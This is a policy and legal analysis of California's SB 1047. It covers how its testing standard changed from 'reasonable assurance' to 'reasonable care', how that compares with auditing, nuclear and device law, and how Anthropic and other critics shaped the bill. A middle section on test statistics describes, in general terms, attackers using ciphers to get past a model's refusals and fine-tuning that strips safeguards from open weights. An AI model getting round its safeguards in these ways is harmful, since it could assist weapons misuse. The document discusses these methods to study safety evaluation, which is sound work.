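Medical device law comes closest to the wording of SB 1047's July text. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the evidence for a device's safety must "adequately demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings. The FDA must also have reasonable assurance that the device is effective, meaning that it gives clinically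 significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

Valid scientific evidence includes controlled trials, other well-designed studies and well-documented case histories. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions can't establish that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify one whose safety is questionable. The same rule makes sense for AI tests. One report of a model helping with a weapon is reason to investigate, but anecdotes about a model's refusals do little to show that it is safe.

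The statute behind these rules, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, sorts devices into three classes. Class III, the strictest, requires FDA approval before sale. A device belongs there if there is too little information to show that lighter controls would be adequate, and if it also supports life, is important for preventing serious illness, or presents a potential unreasonable risk.

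A manufacturer can ask the FDA in advance for a meeting about how to prove a device's effectiveness, and within 30 days of the meeting the agency must specify in writing what type of evidence is necessary. That answer binds the agency unless following it could endanger public health. Panels of outside experts review devices, and a panel considering a specific device must include at least two voting members with relevant clinical or similar expertise and one who knows the technology.

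The FDA's rules also require a well-controlled trial to use a device standardised in design and performance. Under the premarket approval rules reproduced by Lexaris, a manufacturer seeking approval to modify a class III device files a supplement to its original application, so approval for one version of a heart valve does not automatically cover every later version.

### The conditions in 2024

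Regulators and auditors can make these findings because they have agreed methods, data about past failures, qualified assessors, and a clear definition of what they are assessing. In 2024 frontier AI had each of these, but to a lesser degree than the older fields did.

| Condition | Auditing | Nuclear licensing | Medical devices | Frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed methods | Auditing standards and sampling | Siting rules and acceptance criteria | Controlled trials | Common techniques, but no agreed pass marks |
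| Failure data | Past frauds and errors | Earthquake records and reactor experience | Trials and patient injuries | Many broken safeguards, no known critical harms |
| Qualified assessor | Independent auditor | NRC staff and licensing boards | FDA staff and expert panels | Developers and a small number of outside testers |
| Defined object | Accounts for a stated period | A particular plant and site | A device and its intended uses | A model that others could modify |

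Developers tested models for danger by asking them questions on biology and computer security, hiring experts to try to get past the safeguards, and comparing what people could do with and without a model's help. But no recognised body had decided how skilled the experts should be, how long they should try, or what result was good enough.

The biggest gap was in data on failures. Users were constantly finding ways to make models ignore their restrictions, so developers knew a lot about how safeguards fail. But nobody knew how often such a failure would lead to a catastrophe, because no model was known to have caused one and developers had only a partial view of how many people had tried to use one that way. The geologists at North Anna had more to work with, since they could compare twelve earthquakes with thousands of reservoirs that had none.

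Some people, including weapons scientists and computer security experts, were qualified to judge parts of the evidence. Britain and the United States had recently set up government institutes to test AI models, and a few private groups did similar work. But AI auditors were not a licensed profession, and SB 1047 would not have required outside audits until 2028. Under the June and July texts, the developer made the initial judgment about its own product, and an auditor with a comparable stake in a company would fail the PCAOB's independence test.

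An AI model is in one way a better-defined test object than a reactor. A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, while two reactors built from the same drawings will have different welds. But the July standard also applied to derivatives, including versions that other people had fine-tuned, so the developer could not specify everything it had to give assurance about.

### Three thousand failed attacks

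The earlier calculation for 300 failed attacks also works for larger tests. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a model to help with a nerve agent, and none succeeds. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, *p*, is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1 percent

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. If the true success rate were higher than 0.1 percent, fewer than one in twenty such experiments would produce no successes. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the model is safe.

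The test can't rule out a success rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean about 1,000 successes in a million similar attempts, though the true number might be zero.

Whether 1,000 successes would be tolerable depends on what the testers counted as a success. A thousand vague hints that a chemist would already know might do little damage, but even one complete and workable procedure could be intolerable. Auditors use the concept of materiality to decide which errors matter, while SB 1047 relied on the word "unreasonable".

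The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Testers might, for example, write 30 basic prompts and make 100 small variations of each. If each prompt works either in all its variations or in none, the test amounts to 30 attempts rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearly 10 percent.

The bound also doesn't cover methods of attack that the testers never sampled. Suppose they wrote every request in plain English and recorded no successes, but the model would answer half of all requests written in a certain cipher. If 1 percent of real attackers used the cipher, the overall success rate would be 0.5 percent, or 5,000 in a million, five times the supposed upper limit. Attackers also share what works, so the proportion using the cipher would probably rise. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing invoices at random from a complete list, but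 nobody has a complete list of the ways people will attack a model.

Later modifications cause a more basic problem. If someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, the 3,000 results describe the old version, and the testers have no upper bound for the new one because they haven't tested it. They could fine-tune the model themselves and test it again, as the earlier drafts of the bill expected, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fine-tuning they tried.

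A developer can sometimes avoid these problems with a different kind of evidence. The saprolite at North Anna showed that the fault had not moved at all, so there was no need to investigate every small tremor. Similarly, if experts removed a model's refusals, trained it further on chemistry and found that it still got elementary steps wrong, it would matter much less which prompts an attacker used. This argument works best for a model that is clearly too weak to help an attacker, and fails once the model has the knowledge and only its safeguards prevent people from using it.

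### Proof or professional judgment

One could read "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047 as a demand for proof that nobody could give. In auditing, the term means a high level of assurance and requires persuasive evidence. An auditor with as little evidence as AI developers had would have to decline to give an opinion. Device law excludes much of the informal evidence AI developers might have offered. If a court had expected evidence as good as these fields require, a developer could hardly have met the July standard for a capable model and everything others might turn it into.

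Still, "proof" is the wrong word for what these older laws require. The court in *North Anna* rejected the strictest standard of proof, and neither the PCAOB nor the bill's own definition required certainty. On the other reading, reasonable assurance was a professional judgment that a developer could justify with the best available evidence while admitting what it didn't know. The nuclear siting rules support this reading well, because regulators applied them while conceding that they lacked the experience to write detailed standards.

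Under the older laws, however, an independent auditor, the NRC or the FDA decides whether the evidence is sufficient. SB 1047 would have let the developer decide first, and the Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court later. Judges defer to the NRC because Congress assigned that decision to an expert agency. They would have had no such reason to defer to a company judging its own model, and no official acceptance criteria to apply instead.

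The professional-judgment reading fits the text better, but it would not have made the standard easy to meet. A developer could probably have justified its judgment for a model if experts had tried to bring out the relevant abilities and failed. For a more capable model whose safety depended on safeguards, the evidence available in 2024 might have been too weak. Nuclear and device regulators withhold approval in that situation, and Congress accepted that this would keep some reactors and devices off the market. But the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. SB 1047's standard did not spell out any such comparison, so a developer could not have known how much a model's usefulness would count.

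## The objections and the bargaining of summer 2024

Trade groups objected to the testing standard before it contained the words "reasonable assurance". On 8 May the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other groups, including the Software and Information Industry Association, wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee. In their letter, SIIA (2024), they said the certainty that developers would have to swear to was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". They also asked how near a model could come to a hazardous capability before it was too close, and what would make a margin for safety unreasonable. The bill had no answer to either question, and by the end of June legislators had deleted the wording behind both.

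Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, attacked the newer wording in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm correctly pointed out that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as something less than certainty. It wrote that courts might eventually settle the meaning, but that the uncertainty would discourage development in the meantime.

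The firm thought the vagueness was worse because a company officer had to certify the risks under penalty of perjury. Officers would have to decide which harms to mention and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. The firm expected lawyers to tell their clients to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less useful. It cited research on financial reporting in which more disclosure, past a certain point, was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

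Other critics said the science was not ready. In June Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that developers lacked the standardised evaluations they would need to confirm "with confidence" that a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

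Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, developed the argument in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state Assembly, on 19 August. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that researchers disagreed even about its scope and definitions. One of their examples was a dispute over whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. They cited a statistical analysis that they believed had debunked the claim that this happens. The example does show disagreement, but it gives little support to their case against testing, because testers have more warning of dangerous abilities if abilities develop gradually.

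The two members concluded that such a restrictive law had no "evidentiary basis." They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Whether the bill demanded certainty

Many opponents described the bill as stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) collects claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech wrote in a letter that this degree of confidence was "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that it would be that difficult, but said the bill required only reasonable assurance when the letter appeared.

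NVCA (2024), a letter from the National Venture Capital Association, is the clearest case of an objection to outdated text. On 6 August the association objected to the "unrealistic" requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, words Wiener had removed two months earlier. Several of the association's sentences closely follow the trade groups' letter of May, which may explain why it cited the old wording. This overlap also means that the number of opposing letters overstates how many organisations had studied the current text.

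On the same day, Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, also objected to a requirement that was no longer in the bill. It wrote that certifying a model's safety before training would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst", but the Assembly had removed that certificate in June along with the limited duty exemption. The complaint still had some force because developers needed a protocol before training that provided reasonable assurance.

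Anthropic had read the bill closely, but even its description of the tests left out the bill's allowance for some risk. It said the tests had to give reasonable assurance that a model "will not cause a catastrophe".

The practical objection still stands after the legal claim is corrected. Brookings acknowledged that testers have trouble finding everything a frontier model can do, and that the industry was still working out how to do it. A developer might have been unable to reach even moderate confidence about a capable model. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the definition also still applies.

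The bill's sponsors replied in their FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that many developers had already adopted testing and disclosure similar to what the bill required, and that developers would assess their own models without waiting for a government agency's approval. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi answered the members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the co-sponsors. He cited the leading companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and the guidance on managing these risks that NIST had released in July. He also said that the bill did not oblige anyone to follow NIST's guidance, which was still a draft.

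The commitments were no better evidence of how much assurance tests could provide than they had been when the Senate staff cited them in April. Gandhi had a better answer by the time he wrote, because Wiener had changed the standard to reasonable care. He argued that the bill "simply requires" reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. A sponsor could now admit that the science was immature and still defend the testing clause. Wiener told Lofgren that legislators would never pass a law if they waited for the standards to become completely clear.

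### Objections that either standard would have faced

Most of the opposition had little to do with the level of assurance required of developers. Investors wrote mainly about startups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training and that the bill also covered people who merely modified a large model. Brookings thought the second claim was based on a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. Engine expected the thresholds to cover different companies over time as computing became cheaper.

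Several critics wanted the federal government, rather than California, to regulate AI. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. Andreessen Horowitz argued that its burden on interstate commerce was heavy enough to be unconstitutional. OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted federal action. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his reply to the company, Wiener said that OpenAI had not criticised a single specific provision. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quotes two former OpenAI employees, who wrote to Newsom that the company claimed to do most of what the bill required already, which raised doubts about how strong its commitments were.

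Google objected in equally general terms. Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, told legislators in June that the bill would undercut innovation and do little about known risks, according to the political newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

The argument over open models overlaps with the one over testing. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them, and the company can't take them back. Mozilla (2024), maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations that support open AI development, about the bill's potential harm to open-source work. Wiener told a sceptical audience of startup founders that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Critics feared that liability would lead companies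 such as Meta to stop releasing their models.

According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that kept its weights private could cite its safeguards as a reason for confidence, but one that published its weights needed evidence that the model would be safe with the safeguards removed, which is much harder to get for a capable model. Sherman's complaint about missing standards therefore applied especially to Meta. He also said the bill put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source providers. Changing "assurance" to "care" would help a company that published its weights only if a careful developer could still decide to publish.

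### Anthropic's proposal

Unlike most of the other critics, Anthropic offered a replacement. It wrote on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the bill's last stop before the Assembly floor. Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written, would support it if legislators made all of its amendments, and might or might not support it if they made only some.

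Anthropic accepted much of the case for a law. It believed that models would probably soon be capable of catastrophic misuse, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the danger. It also supported the idea of safety and security protocols. Its own equivalent was the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for catastrophic capabilities and adds protections when a model crosses a set threshold. Anthropic had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it effective. It considered the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on training.

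Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement, meaning lawsuits over inadequate precautions before anyone has been hurt. The state could seek large penalties if a developer's tests fell short of reasonable assurance. Anthropic thought this might suit an industry with known best practices, but wrote that in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". It gave its own policy as evidence. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining it, yet the first product launch "uncovered many ambiguities".

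This is some of the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from a company that had done the testing and wanted a law. But the company also had a stake in the outcome, since it would have been a defendant in any such lawsuit. The letter didn't describe the ambiguities, so a reader can't tell whether they concerned minor procedures or the central question of whether a model was safe. Either way, a plan can be useful to the people who wrote it long before an outsider could fairly enforce it against them.

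Anthropic proposed that each developer of a covered model write and publish a protocol whose contents the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. The Attorney General could still sue a company that had no protocol, failed to follow its own, or made materially false statements about it. The state could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer would be liable only after a catastrophe. It would share liability if a protocol that fell short of best practices or relevant standards had materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

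Anthropic proposed a clause making the quality of a company's protocol a factor in deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the company had exercised "reasonable care." It did not ask Wiener to replace "reasonable assurance" with that phrase in the testing clause. Its plan would have set no state standard for the tests to meet in advance.

Suppose a company published a protocol whose only test was a short multiple-choice chemistry quiz, gave its model the quiz, and reported the score honestly. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have argued in court that the quiz did not provide reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have acted over the quiz itself unless a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. Anthropic was relying on the threat of liability to deter the company from adopting such a protocol.

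Anthropic argued that courts rightly don't hold a laptop's manufacturer responsible when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have stopped it. But a developer can in principle train a model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic believed that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures to prevent them. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) likened the bill to making the designer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with it. The two comparisons differ in how much control the developer keeps. Anthropic's works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, and the Chamber's fits better once someone has downloaded the weights and trained the model to behave differently.

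The letter made smaller requests about testing too. Anthropic called protocols "wet clay" and wanted legislators to expect less precision and reproducibility from them, because it feared locking the industry into poor methods. It said a company could not practically describe every pre-deployment test before starting a training run that might last months. It also asked for a fix to a clause that could be read as forbidding outside testers from using a model until a developer had tested it. This was a narrower version of the catch-22 the Chamber had alleged.

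Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which it feared would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. It asked for the bill to remove references to perjury and the rules on customer checks and pricing, and to give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The proposal drew criticism from people who shared Anthropic's stated worry about catastrophes. In a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, one writer pointed out that the Attorney General's power to sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan was the bill's main means of preventing a disaster in advance. Liability afterwards does less if the harm is irreversible or costs more than the company could pay. The writer was also unconvinced by the request for less reproducible testing, because they doubted that a company unable to write down a precise procedure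 could carry it out reliably. But the writer thought it "extremely unclear" whether the state would have used the power to sue well, and was unsure whether the bill as a whole would do more good than harm.

Anthropic and Lofgren both thought that nobody yet knew how to test these models properly. Lofgren concluded that California should not legislate yet, while Anthropic concluded that the state should make companies publish their methods and pay for the failures. Each conclusion depends not only on the science but also on how soon one expects dangerous models and how far one trusts companies in the meantime.

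### Who caused the change

In early August, Wicks's committee had placed the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money (CalChamber, 2024). On 15 August, 23 days after the date on Anthropic's letter, the committee released the bill with Wiener's amendments, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout.

Industry pressure almost certainly shaped the amendments as a package. In a statement quoted by Zeff (2024) in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry". Crouse quotes him as adding that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had requested. He had already changed this standard once, in June, to meet industry concerns.

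There is less evidence about what prompted the change to "reasonable care." Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained each amendment in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to worried stakeholders, and the removal of the pricing rules to feedback from startups and larger companies. He did not attribute "reasonable care" to anyone. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways, that people can't foresee all potential harms, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort liability. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) also described the new phrase as a well-established common law standard. Crouse lists the new wording in a section on Anthropic's input, but among "other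 changes" rather than the requests she says the company won.

Anthropic is still the most likely source of the change. Its letter cited "reasonable assurance" as an example of the bill's flaws, and the August text made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to reasonable care, much as the company had suggested. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital association, Engine and Lofgren criticised the bill in the two weeks before the amendment, but none proposed reasonable care as an alternative. The letter from eight California members of Congress urging a veto came too late to explain the change. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* dates its release to the day the committee acted.

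The phrase was not new to the bill's supporters, however. The sponsors' FAQ, which still describes the pricing rules that Wiener removed in August, says that developers should "take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing very serious harms". If that passage is as old as the one on pricing, the sponsors were already explaining the bill this way while its text required "reasonable assurance". In that case, they could have seen the new wording as a small concession or as a better statement of what they had meant.

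Brookings suggested that the false claims about certainty also "likely played a role" in removing the old standard. This is plausible, because a sponsor tired of explaining that assurance doesn't mean proof would have a good reason to choose a more familiar term. But Brookings offered no statement from Wiener or his staff to support it, and Calvin's explanation mentions the unpredictability of models, not misunderstandings about the bill.

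None of these accounts identifies who first suggested the substitution. Most likely, industry opposition made Wiener willing to compromise, Anthropic's letter supplied the phrase or at least drew attention to it, and the sponsors found it easy to accept because it suited the uncertainty about testing that everyone acknowledged. Wiener went further than Anthropic in one respect, by applying reasonable care to what developers did before any harm occurred. Wicks told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that legislators were looking for rules that allowed "some of those guardrails to exist" without stifling innovation.

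The amendments mostly failed to win over the bill's critics. Anthropic moved furthest. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, it placed the new version halfway between its own proposal and the original bill, and said that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the added flexibility but still opposed the bill, because better wording did not address the lack of evaluations. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed to be "more about optics than substance" and would appease only a couple of leading companies.

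The California Chamber of Commerce raised its earlier objection to the new phrase as well. In its floor alert of 23 August, it asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" that someone would later use it to cause a critical harm.

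## The August 2024 text, clause by clause

Wiener's August amendments to SB 1047 changed the text dated 3 July. The table compares that text with the enrolled copy sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Subject | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the protocol | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
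| Testing in the protocol | "Specific tests and test results" sufficient for reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives pose no unreasonable risk | A "testing procedure" that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether they pose one |
| Deadline for specifying the tests | Before training | Before release |
| Assessment before release | Required | Required |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden |
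| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
| Report on compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury, sent to the Frontier Model Division | Statement sent to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the division in full | Published with redactions; full versions open to the Attorney General |
| Civil penalties for poor testing | Available before any harm | Only for harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety |

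### The testing clause

The July clause required a developer to specify, before training, its tests and the results that would be enough to conclude that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The August clause instead required a procedure for finding out whether they did. A plan that could produce only inconclusive results did not meet the July clause, but it could meet the August clause if a careful developer would have used the same plan.

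Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. It gives 60 volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills. Six of the 30 volunteers who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 30 who have only the internet. The model may have doubled a beginner's chances, but if it made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large in its favour almost a quarter of the time. The developer can't claim reasonable assurance from these numbers, so under the July text it would have needed a bigger trial or other evidence, such as proof that its safeguards worked. Under the August text, a court would ask whether testing 60 volunteers was careful enough, given the cost of a bigger trial and what other companies do.

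The August clause also left out the pass mark. Under the July text, a developer might have promised to hold back its model if more than 15 percent of the volunteers using it succeeded, and the state would have had that number before anyone saw the results. The enrolled text still required the protocol to be objective enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. But a developer could meet that requirement without giving any number, by promising to run a trial and have its safety team review the results.

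The protocol's overall aim changed in the same way. The July text required that following the protocol give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk. The August text required the protocol to set out protections that would meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing one. If a company followed its protocol and still produced a dangerous model, that would have been good evidence against the protocol under the July standard but weaker evidence under the August one, because reasonable care does not always prevent bad results.

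The new clause looks like the product of quick editing. It required a procedure to take care, which only the people who write and run it can do. Read literally, it also required the procedure to evaluate whether "both" the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could have argued that its work was over once it found that the original model posed no such risk. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because the protocol also had to describe in detail how the procedure assessed post-training modifications.

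Some readers missed the change. *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, still lists reasonable assurance and "tests and test results" among the protocol's required contents.

### What stayed strict

The bill required a company to assess a model's dangers before release, and this requirement did not mention care. A company that skipped the assessment could not excuse itself by showing that it had been careful elsewhere.

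The phrase "specific tests and test results" also survived, in a different place. In July it described what a developer had to commit to before training. In the enrolled text it described what the developer had to record before release, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. The developer had to make these records only "as and when reasonably possible", but had to keep them for as long as the model was on the market and for five years afterwards. The bill did not require developers to publish the records or send them to the state, so few outsiders could have repeated the tests. Auditors could see the records if they needed to, and the Attorney General could presumably have demanded them in a lawsuit.

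Wiener left in place the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered most internal use, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house to write its software. It applied if the risk existed, even if the developer had failed to find it. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarises the ban as applying when unreasonable risks "are found", but the bill did not include that condition.

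A developer with inconclusive tests might therefore have met the testing clause in full and still have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. It doesn't settle whether this person knows only what the developer could have known at the time, or also what came out later. If a court allowed hindsight, a developer could have taken reasonable care and still broken the ban. Otherwise, a careful developer would rarely have broken it, and the ban would have applied mainly to companies that saw the danger and went ahead, or that never looked for it.

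The August wording made the Attorney General's task harder. Under the July text, the state could have won a case about testing by showing that a developer's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion. Under the August text, the state would have had to show either that the developer gathered the evidence carelessly or that the risk was actually unreasonable.

Wiener tightened some other rules. In June, a California Assembly committee had rewritten the bill to require outside audits from 2028, and the enrolled text moved the date up to 1 January 2026. There were hardly any auditors in the field, and the Government Operations Agency had until 2027 to issue its first regulations, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors" to guide them. Each audit report had to identify any breaches it found, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy, so a company with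 poor tests risked public criticism well before any court case.

The August amendments also changed what counted as a dangerous test result. The bill already excluded harms from publicly accessible information, but the amendments limited this exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably get. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers to help someone make a bioweapon. A developer could not dismiss that result on the grounds that a virologist could have found the papers.

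Another amendment helped developers by adding the word "materially", so that a model had to make a real contribution to the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expects judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model. To answer that, testers would have needed a comparison group, like the 30 volunteers who had only the internet.

### Timing, penalties and the regulator

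Developers no longer had to choose their specific tests before training. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that testing "can be an iterative process" and that developers may be unable to specify every test at the start. Anthropic had made much the same point in July. If someone published a better test during a long training run, the new rule let developers use it without first rewriting the protocol.

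The bill also let developers choose their tests after seeing how the model behaved. If the volunteer trial went badly, a company could design a different one. It had to record only the tests it "used in the assessment", though an auditor might have noticed that a trial was missing.

The change to penalties addressed Anthropic's (2024) main complaint from July, which was about enforcement before any harm. The state could now fine a developer for poor testing only if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. However, the harm did not have to be a critical harm. If a developer's poor testing led to a cyberattack that did $20,000 of damage, far below the threshold for a critical harm, the Attorney General could still have sought a fine based on the cost of the model's training compute.

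The Attorney General could also still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes this as a high bar, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies, but a court could order any relief it thought appropriate.

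Auditors lacked this protection from penalties. The state could fine an auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the auditing rules, without showing that anyone was harmed. An auditor who recklessly reviewed bad tests could therefore have paid a fine while the company that ran the tests paid nothing.

Statements of compliance replaced the certificates that company officers had to sign under penalty of perjury. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign one within 30 days of a model's release and every year after. The statement had to give the outcome of the pre-release assessment and assess the risk that the company's protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm even if the company complied with it. This suited the new standard, because an officer could admit gaps in the evidence without contradicting a sworn claim that the tests gave reasonable assurance. Lying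 would still have carried legal risks under existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies.

Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, which might in time have worked out how much testing was enough. The Government Operations Agency took over its three main jobs: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The rules for auditors became binding, but developers only had to consider guidance from the agency, NIST and other reputable bodies, not follow it. Campus Technology therefore overstated the requirement when it described reasonable care as including adherence to NIST's safety standards.

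### The sponsors' explanation

The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* justifies "reasonable care" by pointing out that models are unpredictable and that nobody can foresee every harm they might do. This is a sensible reason to judge developers by their conduct. Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, so any claim about a model's overall risk goes beyond the test results. A duty of care requires developers only to look for the dangers a reasonable person would look for.

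The same facts could support a stricter rule, though. The nuclear siting rules in *North Anna* also acknowledged a lack of experience, and required safeguards that reflected the uncertainty. A legislator who thought models were unpredictable might have restored the safety margin from the bill's early drafts. The sponsors' explanation doesn't address this alternative. The surviving release ban partly does, since unforeseen behaviour could still make a model too dangerous to release.

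The overview also understates the change by describing the new wording as a clarification of the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk. The developer with the inconclusive volunteer trial did not have enough evidence to satisfy the July clause, but the same evidence might have satisfied the August clause.

### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic's July letter listed specific changes, so readers can check it against the August text. Most opponents did not offer such a list. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

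| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Before a catastrophe, act only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted | Fines narrowed, but injunctions could enforce every duty |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted | One of four listed factors |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly granted | Office abolished, main powers moved |
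| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Granted | Removed |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Refused | Kept |
| Limit whistleblower rules to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused | Also covered other breaches and dangerous models |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Partly granted | Specific tests due later, still replicable |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before the developer has tested it | Granted | Exception for reasonable evaluation |
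| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Granted | Removed |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Refused | No such exclusion, catch-all kept |
| Have developers publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division | Granted | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly granted | Contractors' duties reduced |
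| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | $10 million adopted, without the 10 percent alternative |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage | Partly granted | Deletion no longer named, secure storage not added |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | 72 hours kept |

Legislators granted five of Anthropic's fifteen requests in full and six in part, and refused four. If each partial concession counts as half, Anthropic got eight of the fifteen, which fits its August letter describing the new bill as "halfway" between its proposal and the original bill.

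The company's request to limit enforcement mattered more than its request to drop the pricing rules, because it affected every decision about testing, while dropping the pricing rules made no difference to testing. The company had wanted sole say over the contents of its protocol until a catastrophe happened or was imminent. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to intervene if a developer's only test was a short chemistry quiz, and auditors would have had to check every year whether the developer had met its duty of care.

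The enrolled text was weaker than Anthropic's proposal on one point. The proposal would have let the state take enforcement action against any company that failed to write or publish a protocol. Under the enrolled text, the state could have sought an injunction against such a company, but it could not have sought a fine unless the failure caused harm or an imminent threat.

Because lawmakers refused to drop the catch-all category, developers still had to consider "other grave harms" comparable to the ones the bill named. They therefore could not plan their tests from a closed list.

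### Wording or enforcement

Wiener changed the testing standard and the penalties in the same set of amendments. Considering each change on its own helps show which mattered more to a developer planning its tests.

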